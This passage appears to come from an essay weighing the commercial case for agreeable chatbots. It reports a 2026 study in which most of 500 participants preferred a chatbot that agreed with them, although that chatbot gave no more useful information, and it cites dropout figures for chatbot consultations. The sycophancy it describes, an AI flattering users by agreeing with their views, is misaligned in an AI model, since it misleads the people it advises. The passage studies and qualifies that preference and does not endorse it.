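The last objection is the commercial one that users may leave a chatbot that argues with them for one that doesn't. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal matter with three unlabeled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed.

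People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot scored no higher than the neutral one for useful information, so people don't seem to prefer it for the quality of its advice.

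This supports the commercial objection, but only for personal advice after a short conversation. Nobody had to pay or switch products, and 45% chose one of the less agreeable chatbots. Someone comparing tax software may care more about accuracy than about feeling understood. BIT's dropout figures suggest that having to consult a chatbot may annoy people more than its questions do. Making people consult a chatbot that gave direct advice lowered the share who finished by 24 percentage points compared with no AI. Replacing the advice with questions lowered it by another 5 points.
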